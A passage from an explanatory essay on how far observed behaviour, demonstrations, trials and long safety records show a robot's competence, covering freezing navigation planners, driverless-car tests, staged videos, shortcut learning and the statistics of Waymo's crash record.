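The robot behaves identically under all three descriptions, in every house and on every staircase, so more watching can't decide between them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest description doesn't work either, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Describing the robot as hopeless at falling downstairs only puts a minus sign in front of the sensible robot's goal and another in front of its planner, which makes the program hardly any longer. Describing it as having no goal requires little more than the policy itself, and every other description must also contain enough information to generate that policy.

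They also argue that the description people would find reasonable is more complex than these odd ones. This part of the argument is weaker and mostly informal. A reasonable account of human behaviour is surely complicated, but it might still be the shortest way to generate behaviour that is itself complicated. A similar argument could be made against physics, because a "law" that just lists everything that ever happens fits all the data. But the version with two minus signs doesn't depend on this part of the argument.

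The theorem is a smaller problem for the visitor than it first appears. Competence doesn't depend on a robot's inner workings, so someone who knew its whole policy and how its surroundings respond could judge its competence without settling what its goals are. The visitor's problem is that they have seen so little of the policy. Goals start to matter when someone wants to know what a robot *could* do but doesn't, such as whether a drone that always avoids rain would cope if its owner sent it into a shower.

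One of the two ways around this problem is to make assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions they didn't get from observation. Presumably one of these is that hardly anyone consistently does the exact opposite of what would help them.

In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) show how explicit assumptions can let a robot estimate a person's goal and abilities together. They had 28 people work with a one-armed robot on a shopping task. Only the person knew the shopping list, and they couldn't tell the robot what was on it. Each partner was also unable to pick up certain items. If the person leaves a jar on the shelf, they may not want it or may not be able to lift it, and the robot's software has to account for both possibilities. Lee and colleagues assume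 that a person pursues one goal throughout each round and that the robot can see whether each attempt succeeds. They define capability as the chance that an attempted action succeeds, and treat the effects of a successful action separately. The teams scored higher with this software than with software that had no model of abilities.

The other solution is to intervene. If the drone's owner gives it only rainy places to choose from, it can't avoid the rain whatever its risk preference, so its success depends on its capability. Lee and colleagues used a related idea in their robot, which could deliberately act out a failure to show its partner what it couldn't pick up. Such a demonstration works only if the robot's designers want people to know its limits.

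### Safety through inaction

A robot can also keep a perfect safety record by hardly moving, so the record alone doesn't show that it is competent. This problem is obvious if the robot never moves, but harder to spot if it moves some of the time.

Roboticists call an extreme form of this the "freezing robot problem". In *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues explain that when a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planning software classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. The problem arises when the software predicts where each pedestrian might go without accounting for people making room. The area each person might occupy grows as the software predicts further ahead, and in a crowd these areas soon cover the whole corridor. A commuter gets through the same crowd by stepping forward and expecting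 others to move a little.

Trautman and colleagues therefore built a planner that anticipates this cooperation. According to *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds: the Case for Cooperation*, it performed about as well as people steering by remote control at roughly one person per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, so being too pessimistic about pedestrians did not make it safe. More than a decade later, *TASC* (2026), a paper about service robots in crowds, still describes freezing as a fault of planners that don't model how people make room.

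A robot that freezes less in crowds may hit people more. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) compares learned policies with ORCA, a conventional planner that calculates which velocities would avoid a collision. In a tight crowd there may be no such velocity, so ORCA stays safe largely by stopping. Learned policies tend to keep going, but they collide when a crowd is denser than those they trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained their own policy in simulation with 11 to 16 pedestrians in a space three metres square, then tested it with up to 21. It froze much less than ORCA and reached its goal in more than 99% of episodes, but did so without a collision in only 86%. It hit someone on roughly one trip in seven, so a hospital might reasonably prefer a robot that freezes.

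Whether standing still is harmless depends on where the robot is. A vacuum cleaner can usually stop for an hour without bothering anyone. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that a woman was stuck at a junction for 50 minutes behind two driverless Waymo taxis, until she called the police. Caution can also cause crashes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, note that a car that brakes earlier or harder than other drivers expect may be hit from behind. Their tests of driverless cars therefore record how cautious a car is, from "aggressive" to "ultra-conservative", separately from whether it collides.

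*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports the results of applying these tests in simulation to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed 6 of 14 tests, and in four of those six it mostly drove more cautiously than it needed to. When pedestrians used marked crossings, it had no collisions in 150 runs and usually waited several seconds after the person had gone. When pedestrians crossed where there was no marking, it collided in 79% of runs. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases, so that isn't the rate to expect in ordinary traffic. But to someone who had watched only the marked crossings, Autoware would have looked like an unusually considerate driver.

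Caution is often part of a person's character, so a driver who is over-careful at one crossing is probably careful at the next. Autoware, however, was over-careful in some situations and dangerous in others. In a simulation of normal traffic, it stopped at a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. It also crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

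### The driving test

The best argument for the visitor's inference is that societies already rely on a similar one when they license drivers, even though lives are at stake. An examiner typically watches a learner drive for less than an hour, in that day's weather. The learner may then drive for decades, including at night, in snow and on roads the examiner has never seen. If brief observation is enough to license a person, it might seem enough to license a robot.

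A driving test works for people partly because the examiner already knows that the learner can recognise a child, understands a police officer's raised hand and wants to stay alive. The test only has to check the driving. Many people who can't drive also fail it, because clumsy driving shows quickly and driving very slowly doesn't help them pass. In Britain, a candidate can fail for undue hesitation. An incompetent learner is therefore fairly unlikely to pass, as the visitor's inference requires.

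New drivers have passed a driving test but still crash more often than experienced ones, so insurers charge them more and many governments restrict what they may do at first. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) argues that ordinary traffic doesn't fully show how capable a driver is and that critical situations are a better measure.

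Nevada gave Google's self-driving Toyota Prius a driving test in May 2012. Two officials from the state's motor vehicle department rode in the car for 22 kilometres around Las Vegas, and it passed. Harris later used official records to report, in *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*, that Google had mapped the area beforehand, chosen the route and set limits on the road and weather conditions. Its engineers had to take control twice, once after the car braked to a halt at some roadworks. The car didn't attempt a roundabout, and one examiner told colleagues that they couldn't fail an applicant for that if Google said the car couldn't handle roundabouts yet.

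That examiner called the car "extra cautious" at crossings and "perhaps overly cautious" near some traffic lights. The car also dealt well with a weaving cyclist and with a pedestrian who ran across the street, which is better evidence of competence because a merely timid car might not have coped. Nevada's licence only allowed Google to test the car. Even so, Nevada let Google choose the route, rule out rain and have a person take over at the roadworks, which no learner driver is allowed to do.

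Even with a stricter test that removed those advantages, the examiner would lack the background knowledge that makes a short test of a person informative. In Robohub's *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars?* (2017), the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton argues that driverless cars won't fail the way people do. With human drivers, small things go wrong constantly, and a crash happens when two or three coincide. Templeton also passes on a colleague's point that certification tests are good at finding the faults testers expect but poor at finding others.

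Waymo's cars are a recent example. In November 2026 the company recalled its robotaxis because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where someone directs the traffic by hand, as Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. California had already banned them from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. An examiner who sees a person obey traffic lights for half an hour can assume that the person would also obey a police officer, but would need to check this separately for a driverless car.

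Liu and colleagues modelled one of their tests on the human driving test, and had to state an assumption that examiners make without noticing, which is that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar cases. The harder the case, the more similar the others have to be. In their worked example, in which another car cuts in, they set the chance of a hidden failure among those similar cases to zero. Autoware's behaviour elsewhere shows that this is optimistic. On a small roundabout, it sometimes got stuck after another car edged in, but only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other. A slightly different position caused no trouble, so an examiner could have watched many cars join the roundabout without seeing the fault.

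The researchers found the fault because they also ran a much longer test, with around 3,500 simulated laps of a town over 936 hours. No learner driver could take a test that long, so robots can be tested more thoroughly than people. Examiners can test the same software for as long as their resources allow, make the test far more dangerous than they could with a person at the wheel, and apply the result to every car with the same software and equipment. However, the result stops applying when the software is updated, whereas a person's driving changes little from one day to the next.

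## What makes a demonstration strong or weak evidence?

Few people will read the results of a 936-hour test like Autoware's. They are more likely to see a demonstration, usually a few minutes long and often in a video that the manufacturer chose to publish. Even if the success it shows is real, viewers also need to know how many attempts failed, whether a person was helping, what the robot was responding to and how closely the setting matched its training.

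### Failed takes

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a car driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. The video lasted nearly four minutes, and according to Fortune (2023) the man in the driver's seat never took control of the steering wheel. According to a caption, he was there only "for legal reasons".

In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified about how the company made a video promoting self-driving. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reports that Tesla had chosen the route in advance and mapped it in 3D. Drivers had to take over during test runs, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself. Elluswamy said the video was intended to portray "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could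 buy in 2016.

Choosing the best take can remove nearly all the value of a success as evidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that a competent car completes a route 95% of the time and an incompetent one 20% of the time. If viewers know that a successful drive was the only attempt, it favours competence by 95 to 20, or nearly 5 to 1. Now suppose the company films ten drives and publishes one that succeeded. An incompetent car would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and a competent one almost certainly would, so the video favours competence by only about 1.1 to 1.

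An uncut video shows that nobody spliced two drives together, but the company may still have thrown away nine other uncut videos. Viewers need to know how many attempts there were and how many failed.

### Hidden helpers

At a Tesla event in October 2024, the company's Optimus humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests. Bloomberg later reported that people had remotely controlled some of what the robots did. A guest impressed by a robot's conversation may therefore have been talking to an employee.

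Remote control is a normal part of developing these machines. Scientific American notes that most humanoids are still learning from remote operators or in simulators. Companies can also be open about it, as with a $20,000 home humanoid from the Californian company 1X. Deccan Herald reports that 1X staff would supplement the robot's limited autonomy by controlling it remotely and teaching it new tasks. A buyer who knows this and watches it load a dishwasher has to ask whether the robot is acting on its own or an operator is controlling it.

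Occasional help is harder to notice. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and stationary Waymo taxis blocked many junctions. Brooks (2026) quotes Waymo's explanation in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a "confirmation check" first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up and some responses came late.

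Brooks takes this to mean that people were looking at images from the cars' cameras and telling the cars what to do. Waymo says it had introduced the checks out of caution and was changing its software so that the cars could act more decisively. On an ordinary day, someone who watched a Waymo cross one dark junction could not tell whether a person had approved the move. The power cut revealed the human help because so many cars needed it at once. A company could also reveal this help by publishing how often people intervene. Brooks expects that rate to determine whether driverless taxis make money, too.

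### Clever Hans

A robot can succeed without help and still be responding to the wrong thing. The standard example of this problem is Clever Hans, a horse that a retired teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. He could often answer strangers even when von Osten was away, so deliberate signalling seemed unlikely.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation by changing what the questioners knew and what Hans could see. Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of his sight. He was competent at reading people but not at arithmetic. Questioners who knew the answer made tiny movements of the head and body, without realising it, as the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw these movements.

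In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier that made a similar mistake. Many of the horse photographs in its training data carried a photographer's tag in one corner, and the classifier had learned to identify horses by the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

Robots can learn shortcuts of this kind whenever two things always occur together in their training data. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives the example of an object that always appears against the same background texture. Let u be the object's shape and position, v the background and a the robot's action. A policy that has learned the right thing satisfies

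P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

which means that once the object is given, changing the background makes no difference to how likely each action is. But if the background is easier to learn, training may produce a policy that depends on it instead, and the two policies will look the same until someone changes the tablecloth.

Many newer robots take instructions in ordinary language, which gives observers another way to misjudge them. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), training data can tie a task to a particular scene, camera position or movement. A robot told to pick up the spoon may do so because robots in its training data always picked up spoons in that scene. Collecting more data helps only if it adds the variation that was missing. An observer can check whether the robot is following the instruction by asking for the cup in the same scene.

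### Home advantage

Success can also depend on how closely the test resembles the robot's training. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five general-purpose robot policies in two ways. In the first, the researchers trained every policy on 100 demonstrations of each task, which people had recorded at the test site with the same robot in the same surroundings. One policy, π0.5, then succeeded in 93.6% of trials with a pair of robot arms across five tasks, including stacking cups and sweeping with a dustpan.

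In the second, evaluators at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, invented tasks using whatever objects they had. The policies received no extra training for these tasks. The researchers also tested three general AI models, among them GPT-6 Astra. None of the eight systems succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts at any category of task.

The tasks also differed, and some of the invented ones were very hard, so home advantage may not explain the whole difference. Familiar conditions may also change which policy looks best. On one type of arm, π0.5 came last of the five policies on the invented tasks but first after training at the test site.

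Success in a familiar setting can still be good evidence for a narrow claim. A factory arm may only ever work at one bench, so its owner has no reason to care how it would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen. It would be a mistake, though, to use its results at the bench to predict its results in the kitchen.

### What happens if it falls

If a humanoid robot crosses a room ten times without falling, that is weak evidence about how likely it is to fall and no evidence about how badly a fall could injure someone standing next to it.

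Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, that people should worry more about the harm a falling robot can do. Today's walking humanoids balance with powerful electric motors, which put a lot of energy into the legs when the robot starts to tip. If the robot recovers, the legs get rid of that energy by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, the legs are still moving fast and can hit anyone in the way, a danger that a demonstration without a fall does not show.

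Small humanoids can make people overconfident about larger ones. Doubling every length in a robot multiplies its mass by 2³, or 8. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so limbs moving at the same speed carry eight times as much energy. A fall releases 16 times as much, because the body is eight times heavier and drops twice as far. Full-size humanoids aren't exact enlargements of small ones, so these figures are only a rough guide. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size robot that is walking.

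One reader asked whether a falling robot could simply cut power to its motors. Brooks replied that the limbs would keep the kinetic energy they already had, "like an axe falling on you". A commenter who appears to work for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, said that keeping robots physically separate from workers is accepted throughout industry. The commenter also called a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure "conservative".

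1X told the Deccan Herald that new mechanisms make its home robot "uniquely safe and compliant around people". According to the same article, the former head of product safety at Figure, another humanoid robot company, sued in November 2025, claiming the company had fired him after he tried to introduce strict safety guidelines. Figure denies this and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

Neither Agility's reply nor 1X's includes a figure for how hard a falling robot would hit someone, and there may not be an agreed way to measure it. In *We know how to build smarter robots* (Kolhar, 2026), a test engineer at Figure, writing in a personal capacity, observes that people can already buy a humanoid for $14,000 with no standardised test protocol behind it. To answer Brooks, a manufacturer could trip its robot beside a crash-test dummy and publish the impact forces.

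### Situations where the choice matters

An observer with only a few minutes will mostly see uninformative behaviour, because a bad policy would have done much the same. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing people a robot's critical states, which are situations where the choice of action greatly affects the outcome. For example, whether a car speeds up or slows down slightly hardly matters on an empty motorway, but it matters a great deal when the car in front brakes hard.

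Their method works for policies that learn from rewards. During training, a neural network learns a score Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward if the robot takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can afterwards. A situation counts as critical if the best action scores much higher than the average action:

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

where the researchers choose the threshold t. Suppose a car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. On the empty motorway these might score 9.7, 10 and 10, so the best is only 0.1 above the average. Behind the braking car they might score 8, −40 and −60, which puts the best almost 39 points above the average.

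Huang and colleagues also define critical situations without using these scores. They train policies to act as randomly as possible wherever it makes little difference to the reward, then call a situation critical if the policy's choice of action is hardly random. In practice they found the scores more reliable.

Both definitions depend on what the robot has learned, which may be wrong. A car's list might leave out pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing, or include an empty crossing where the car needn't stop. It might also pair a real emergency with the wrong response. Drivers can compare the list with their own idea of what matters.

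In the first user study, 72 people judged a policy for Pong, the video game in which paddles hit a ball back and forth. Some learned only that it won 95% of the time, while the others saw a set of critical states that was either correct or contained one kind of error. People who saw the policy choose a wrong action trusted it significantly less than those who saw the correct set. A missing or unnecessary critical state did not significantly change ratings. That is a weakness because a missing critical state may be the most dangerous error and is the hardest to notice. But with only about a dozen people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

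The second study used two policies for steering a simulated car on a motorway. They could not brake, so many crashes were unavoidable. Their overall crash rates were similar, with the better policy crashing once every 700 time steps on average and the worse one once every 640. However, the worse policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one had learned to handle. Each of the 60 participants learned about both policies from either ten critical states for each policy, a minute of ordinary driving or randomly chosen situations. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in new situations.

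Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. They also rated the better policy as more trustworthy, but not significantly so. In situations that mattered, they were less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues count this as a benefit, since they want people to trust good policies more. It is also a reason for care, because the critical states that helped people tell the policies apart also made them more relaxed about the worse one.

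Huang and colleagues leave open whether people should trust a policy that performs very well, at least where it trained, but has the wrong critical states. They suspect people shouldn't, because the errors suggest that the policy will fail in situations unlike its training. The case of Clever Hans supports their suspicion, since the horse performed very well until Pfungst changed the conditions. But the scores come from one network and the actions from another, so a wrong score doesn't always mean a wrong action.

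How strong a demonstration is as evidence probably depends on the claim. If the robot will stay in conditions where someone has tested it thoroughly, its results there are more direct evidence than its scores. If it will work in new conditions, there are no results to rely on, and odd scores are a reason to test the situations they concern first. For example, if a car's list leaves out pedestrians away from marked crossings, an examiner can start by testing the car with a dummy placed away from a crossing.

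Later work supports choosing what people see. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), Tobias Huber and colleagues showed people clips of programs playing Pac-Man. Those who saw important moments understood the programs significantly better than those who saw random ones. This result doesn't settle the question about a policy with a good record and bad critical states.

### Designing a fair trial

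Unlike a demonstration, which is meant to show a robot succeeding, a good trial gives it a fair chance to fail. Chur and colleagues report that robot testing is often ad hoc and that, of the papers they reviewed, 43 focused on simulation testing and only 13 on real-world testing.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for many laboratories to compare policies on real robot arms. A central server picks two policies at random. An evaluator, who doesn't know which policies they are, arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies in turn from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chooses a favourite and explains why.

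Each of these steps removes a way to be misled. Evaluators who know which policy is their own might unintentionally place the cup a little more conveniently for it, much as Hans's questioners moved their heads. Running the policies back to back means that an unnoticed change in the laboratory, such as different lighting the next day, affects both. Random selection stops anyone from matching a favoured policy against weak opponents.

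Evaluators at seven universities made 612 such comparisons between seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the five policies left out of each comparison on the same task, making 4,284 runs in all. RoboArena's ranking agreed with these full results better than the ranking from a conventional test, in which each policy made 44 attempts at a fixed set of 17 tasks. The check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the full results came from the same scenes and tasks as its own comparisons.

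Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but still preferred one, sometimes because it moved more swiftly or confidently. Moving this way may be a real advantage, but apparent confidence can also mislead people about a robot's abilities. A policy can also rank first and still perform poorly. In Nguyen and colleagues' invented tasks, the policy that ranked highest of the five in every category succeeded only 6% to 13% of the time.

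Rankings also depend on where the trials take place. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split their sites into two random halves and ranked the systems separately in each. For two types of robot, the two rankings put about 85% of pairs of systems in the same order. For the SO-101, a cheap single arm, the figure was only 59%, and chance would give 50%.

For each task with extra training, Nguyen and colleagues wrote down the instruction, objects, starting position, time limit and definition of success. If a robot was about to damage something, the evaluator could stop it, and the attempt counted as a failure, whereas a promotional video would leave it out. Evaluators stopped two policies so early that the researchers abandoned one task after a single trial and another after nine, and scored all the remaining trials as zero.

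They also recorded how far each failed attempt got. In a laptop-closing task, one policy began to lower the lid in all 25 trials, but got it halfway down only once and never closed it. Another nearly closed the lid in 24 trials but fully closed it in only 7. The first policy may need to learn how to keep pushing, while the second may only need to push a little harder at the end. On a walking humanoid, five policies all had a success rate of zero across five tasks and 625 trials, but their average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

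A good trial also includes deliberate disturbances. Kolhar recommends testing imitation-trained robots at the edges of their training data, where even a new floor texture or an object at an unfamiliar angle can cause trouble. The most useful disturbances help distinguish between possible explanations for a robot's success. If someone moves a cup while a robot is reaching for it, a policy that tracks the cup will change course, but one that is replaying a memorised movement will close the gripper where the cup used to be.

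RoboArena's varied trials show how often a policy fails across many settings, but they are poorly suited to explaining why, because two scenes in different laboratories differ in dozens of ways at once. Atreya and colleagues therefore see a need for smaller experiments that change one condition at a time, such as the camera angle.

### Checking the robot's assumptions

A robot with a fault can outwardly behave the same as one that is working properly. A robot vacuum cleaner with a dirty cliff sensor may stop at the stairs just as neatly as one with a clean sensor, then eventually fail to stop and fall. A record of the sensor readings would show the difference before the fall.

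Cao, Gautam and colleagues turn this idea into a general method in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*. A robot's designers first list the assumptions behind its software. For a robot arm that sorts coloured blocks, these include an up-to-date camera image, nine blocks on the table and an arm moving at the expected speed. The designers then write small programs, called alignment checkers, that test these assumptions while the robot works. Other programs, called progress checkers, track how much of the task the robot has finished.

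To estimate whether it will finish on time, the robot starts with the time the task should take if nothing goes wrong. It then looks for moments in its past runs when the checkers gave similar results, and adjusts the estimate based on how those runs turned out.

Cao and colleagues tried this on two simulated navigation tasks and on a real arm, which had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks. In four simulated mazes, the number of violated assumptions correlated strongly with the time the robot took (0.78 to 0.89). The alignment checkers were especially useful early on. When the researchers altered the arm's camera settings 54 seconds into a run, its predicted chance of success quickly fell, and the arm later failed. Someone watching at that moment might still have been impressed by the blocks it had already placed.

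Two tests exposed weaknesses in the method. In a simulation, the researchers damaged a robot's wheels so badly that it drove in circles when it tried to go straight. The method's checkers detected the violated assumptions, but it kept predicting success for some time because nothing that severe had happened in its past runs. In another test, a person moved each block away just as the real arm reached for it. The checker that should have detected objects moving by themselves wasn't working properly, so the alignment checkers alone still predicted success. The progress checkers detected the problem within about 40 seconds because the robot wasn't making progress.

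Self-assessment therefore adds evidence that a spectator can't get, but someone has to test it as carefully as the behaviour it assesses. It also takes work to build. Cao and colleagues wrote about 1,100 lines of code to make one of the navigation robots drive and more than 2,700 to make it assess its own performance.

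## How much does a long safe record prove?

Robots in daily use can accumulate millions of successes, which is much stronger evidence than the handful seen in a demonstration. Statisticians can calculate how strong. A long record can show convincingly that a robot rarely fails in common ways, but even hundreds of millions of miles of driving may not be enough to establish how rare fatal crashes are.

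### The rule of three

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has approached the stairs n times and never fallen. If its true chance of falling is p on each approach, and the approaches are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians find the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%, and reject anything higher with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

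n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". After 20 successes in 20 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/20, or 15%. The exact equation gives 13.9%. (*Physical AI* arrives at a slightly higher limit, 16.8%, because it uses a two-sided interval, which replaces the 5% with 2.5%.)

The limit is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. The probability that the true rate is below the limit also depends on how much confidence someone had in the robot beforehand, so "95% confidence" does not mean that this probability is 95%.

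A manufacturer needs about 300,000 approaches to a staircase without a fall to support a claim that its robot vacuum cleaner falls less than once in 100,000 approaches. At 20 approaches a day, that would take one household 41 years. A thousand households could do it in 15 days, as long as their staircases are representative of those the claim covers.

### Driving without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, averaging 25 miles per hour day and night, would take 12.5 years.

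A death during the test increases the distance the cars must drive. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one death, so the cars would need 435 million miles. After two deaths it becomes about 6.3, and they would need 578 million.

Showing that the cars are *better* than human drivers takes much longer, unless they are better by a wide margin. Suppose their true death rate is 20% lower. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths on average and the cars about 43. But a count that averages 43 often varies by six or seven through luck, so the cars would have only an even chance of passing the usual statistical test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of passing, or 215 billion miles if the cars were only 5% better.

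Less serious events are more common, so they require fewer miles:

| What the cars have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| A rate 20% lower, with an 80% chance of passing the test | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Two pairs of researchers had already made this kind of argument in 1993 about software whose failure could kill people, such as an airliner's flight controls. A common target for such software is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show that the software meets this target, which is about 340,000 years on one test rig or 34 years on 10,000 of them.

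Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish such a low rate. They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system chooses what to do by a vote among their outputs. Such a system's calculated reliability is very high if the versions fail independently, but engineers would need just as much testing to confirm that they do.

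Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini offered a rule of thumb in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who knows only that a program has run for a year without failing should give it about an even chance of another failure-free year. A year's clean record is therefore very weak support for a claim about the next thousand years.

### What the calculation assumes

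The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, that the robot's software stays the same and that future conditions resemble past ones, none of which holds for driverless cars.

Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. The Washington Times (2026) reports that robotaxis from Waymo, the largest US operator, drove into freeway construction zones near Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. These 13 failures fell on three days. Successes are repetitive too, so once the cars have driven through a junction safely ten thousand times, another thousand trips in similar traffic reveal little. A fleet's miles therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would.

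Waymo updates its software often, and its published safety record combines all versions. Waymo argues that separating them would reduce statistical power and that researchers commonly pool data on other car safety systems. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the cars have done so far, but a passenger will ride with the latest version, which may have driven only a small share of those miles.

An article on the website Driverless Future objects to Kalra and Paddock's whole approach because of these updates. When one car crashes, engineers can correct the fault in every car or take the whole fleet off the road, so the failure rate should tend to fall with each failure. But an update can also add a fault, as one of Waymo's did in 2025.

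Driverless Future mainly objects that Kalra and Paddock put too much weight on deaths. A car that is much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too, and it can show that it avoids minor crashes within a few million miles. According to the article, it is hard to imagine a car with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers but many more deaths.

This is a good reason to look at all crashes, and Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for injuries and crashes. But the link between minor and fatal crashes comes from experience with human drivers, and a robot can fail in different ways. A car that occasionally drives into a freeway construction zone at speed might barely increase the number of minor crashes but noticeably increase the number of deaths.

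Driverless Future also argues that miles are a poor unit and suggests counting the junctions a car passes through instead. About a quarter of US driving in 2015 was on interstate highways, but only about 12% of fatal crashes happened there, so a company could improve its figures by testing on easy roads. Waymo deals with part of this problem by comparing its cars with people driving in the same places.

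### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 55 fewer, which implies about three such crashes instead of about 58. The cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, which works out to roughly 180 instead of more than 1,000.

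Luck can't plausibly explain the difference between 3 and 58, because a count of 3 is hard to reconcile with a true average much above 9. Waymo could show its improvement without billions of miles because serious injuries are more common than deaths and the improvement is far larger than Kalra and Paddock's 20%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the figure of 58 is right.

Waymo calculates this benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates. It uses only the counties where its cars operate, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For the any-injury comparison, Waymo raises the human figure to account for a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look worse in that comparison.

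Some other choices may favour Waymo. A crash counts as serious only if a police report confirms it, and Waymo labels a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes one from October 2025, when a Waymo stopped in the right lane of a freeway just past an entrance ramp. A car trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Police records of human crashes leave out untouched vehicles too, but a robot that stops in strange places might cause more crashes without being touched than human drivers do.

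Many of Waymo's cars are also empty between passengers, so fewer people are in them to get hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off fell by 82% as well, and its own airbags work even when the car is empty.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers it includes. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, and Driverless Future argues that no society would accept a machine that crashes as often as they do. Waymo says that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone.

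Waymo's figures count every crash regardless of blame, so they understate how well the cars drive. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Where the Waymo may have been at fault, it had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long. The reviewers relied on Waymo's own crash reports.

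### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, made its own comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. It excluded freeways and used Waymo's own mileage figures because no one else has them.

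The researchers had to make the driverless cars' crash reports comparable with those of human drivers. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report even a driverless car's trivial bumps, which human drivers rarely report. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. To be cautious, they counted uncertain cases as reportable.

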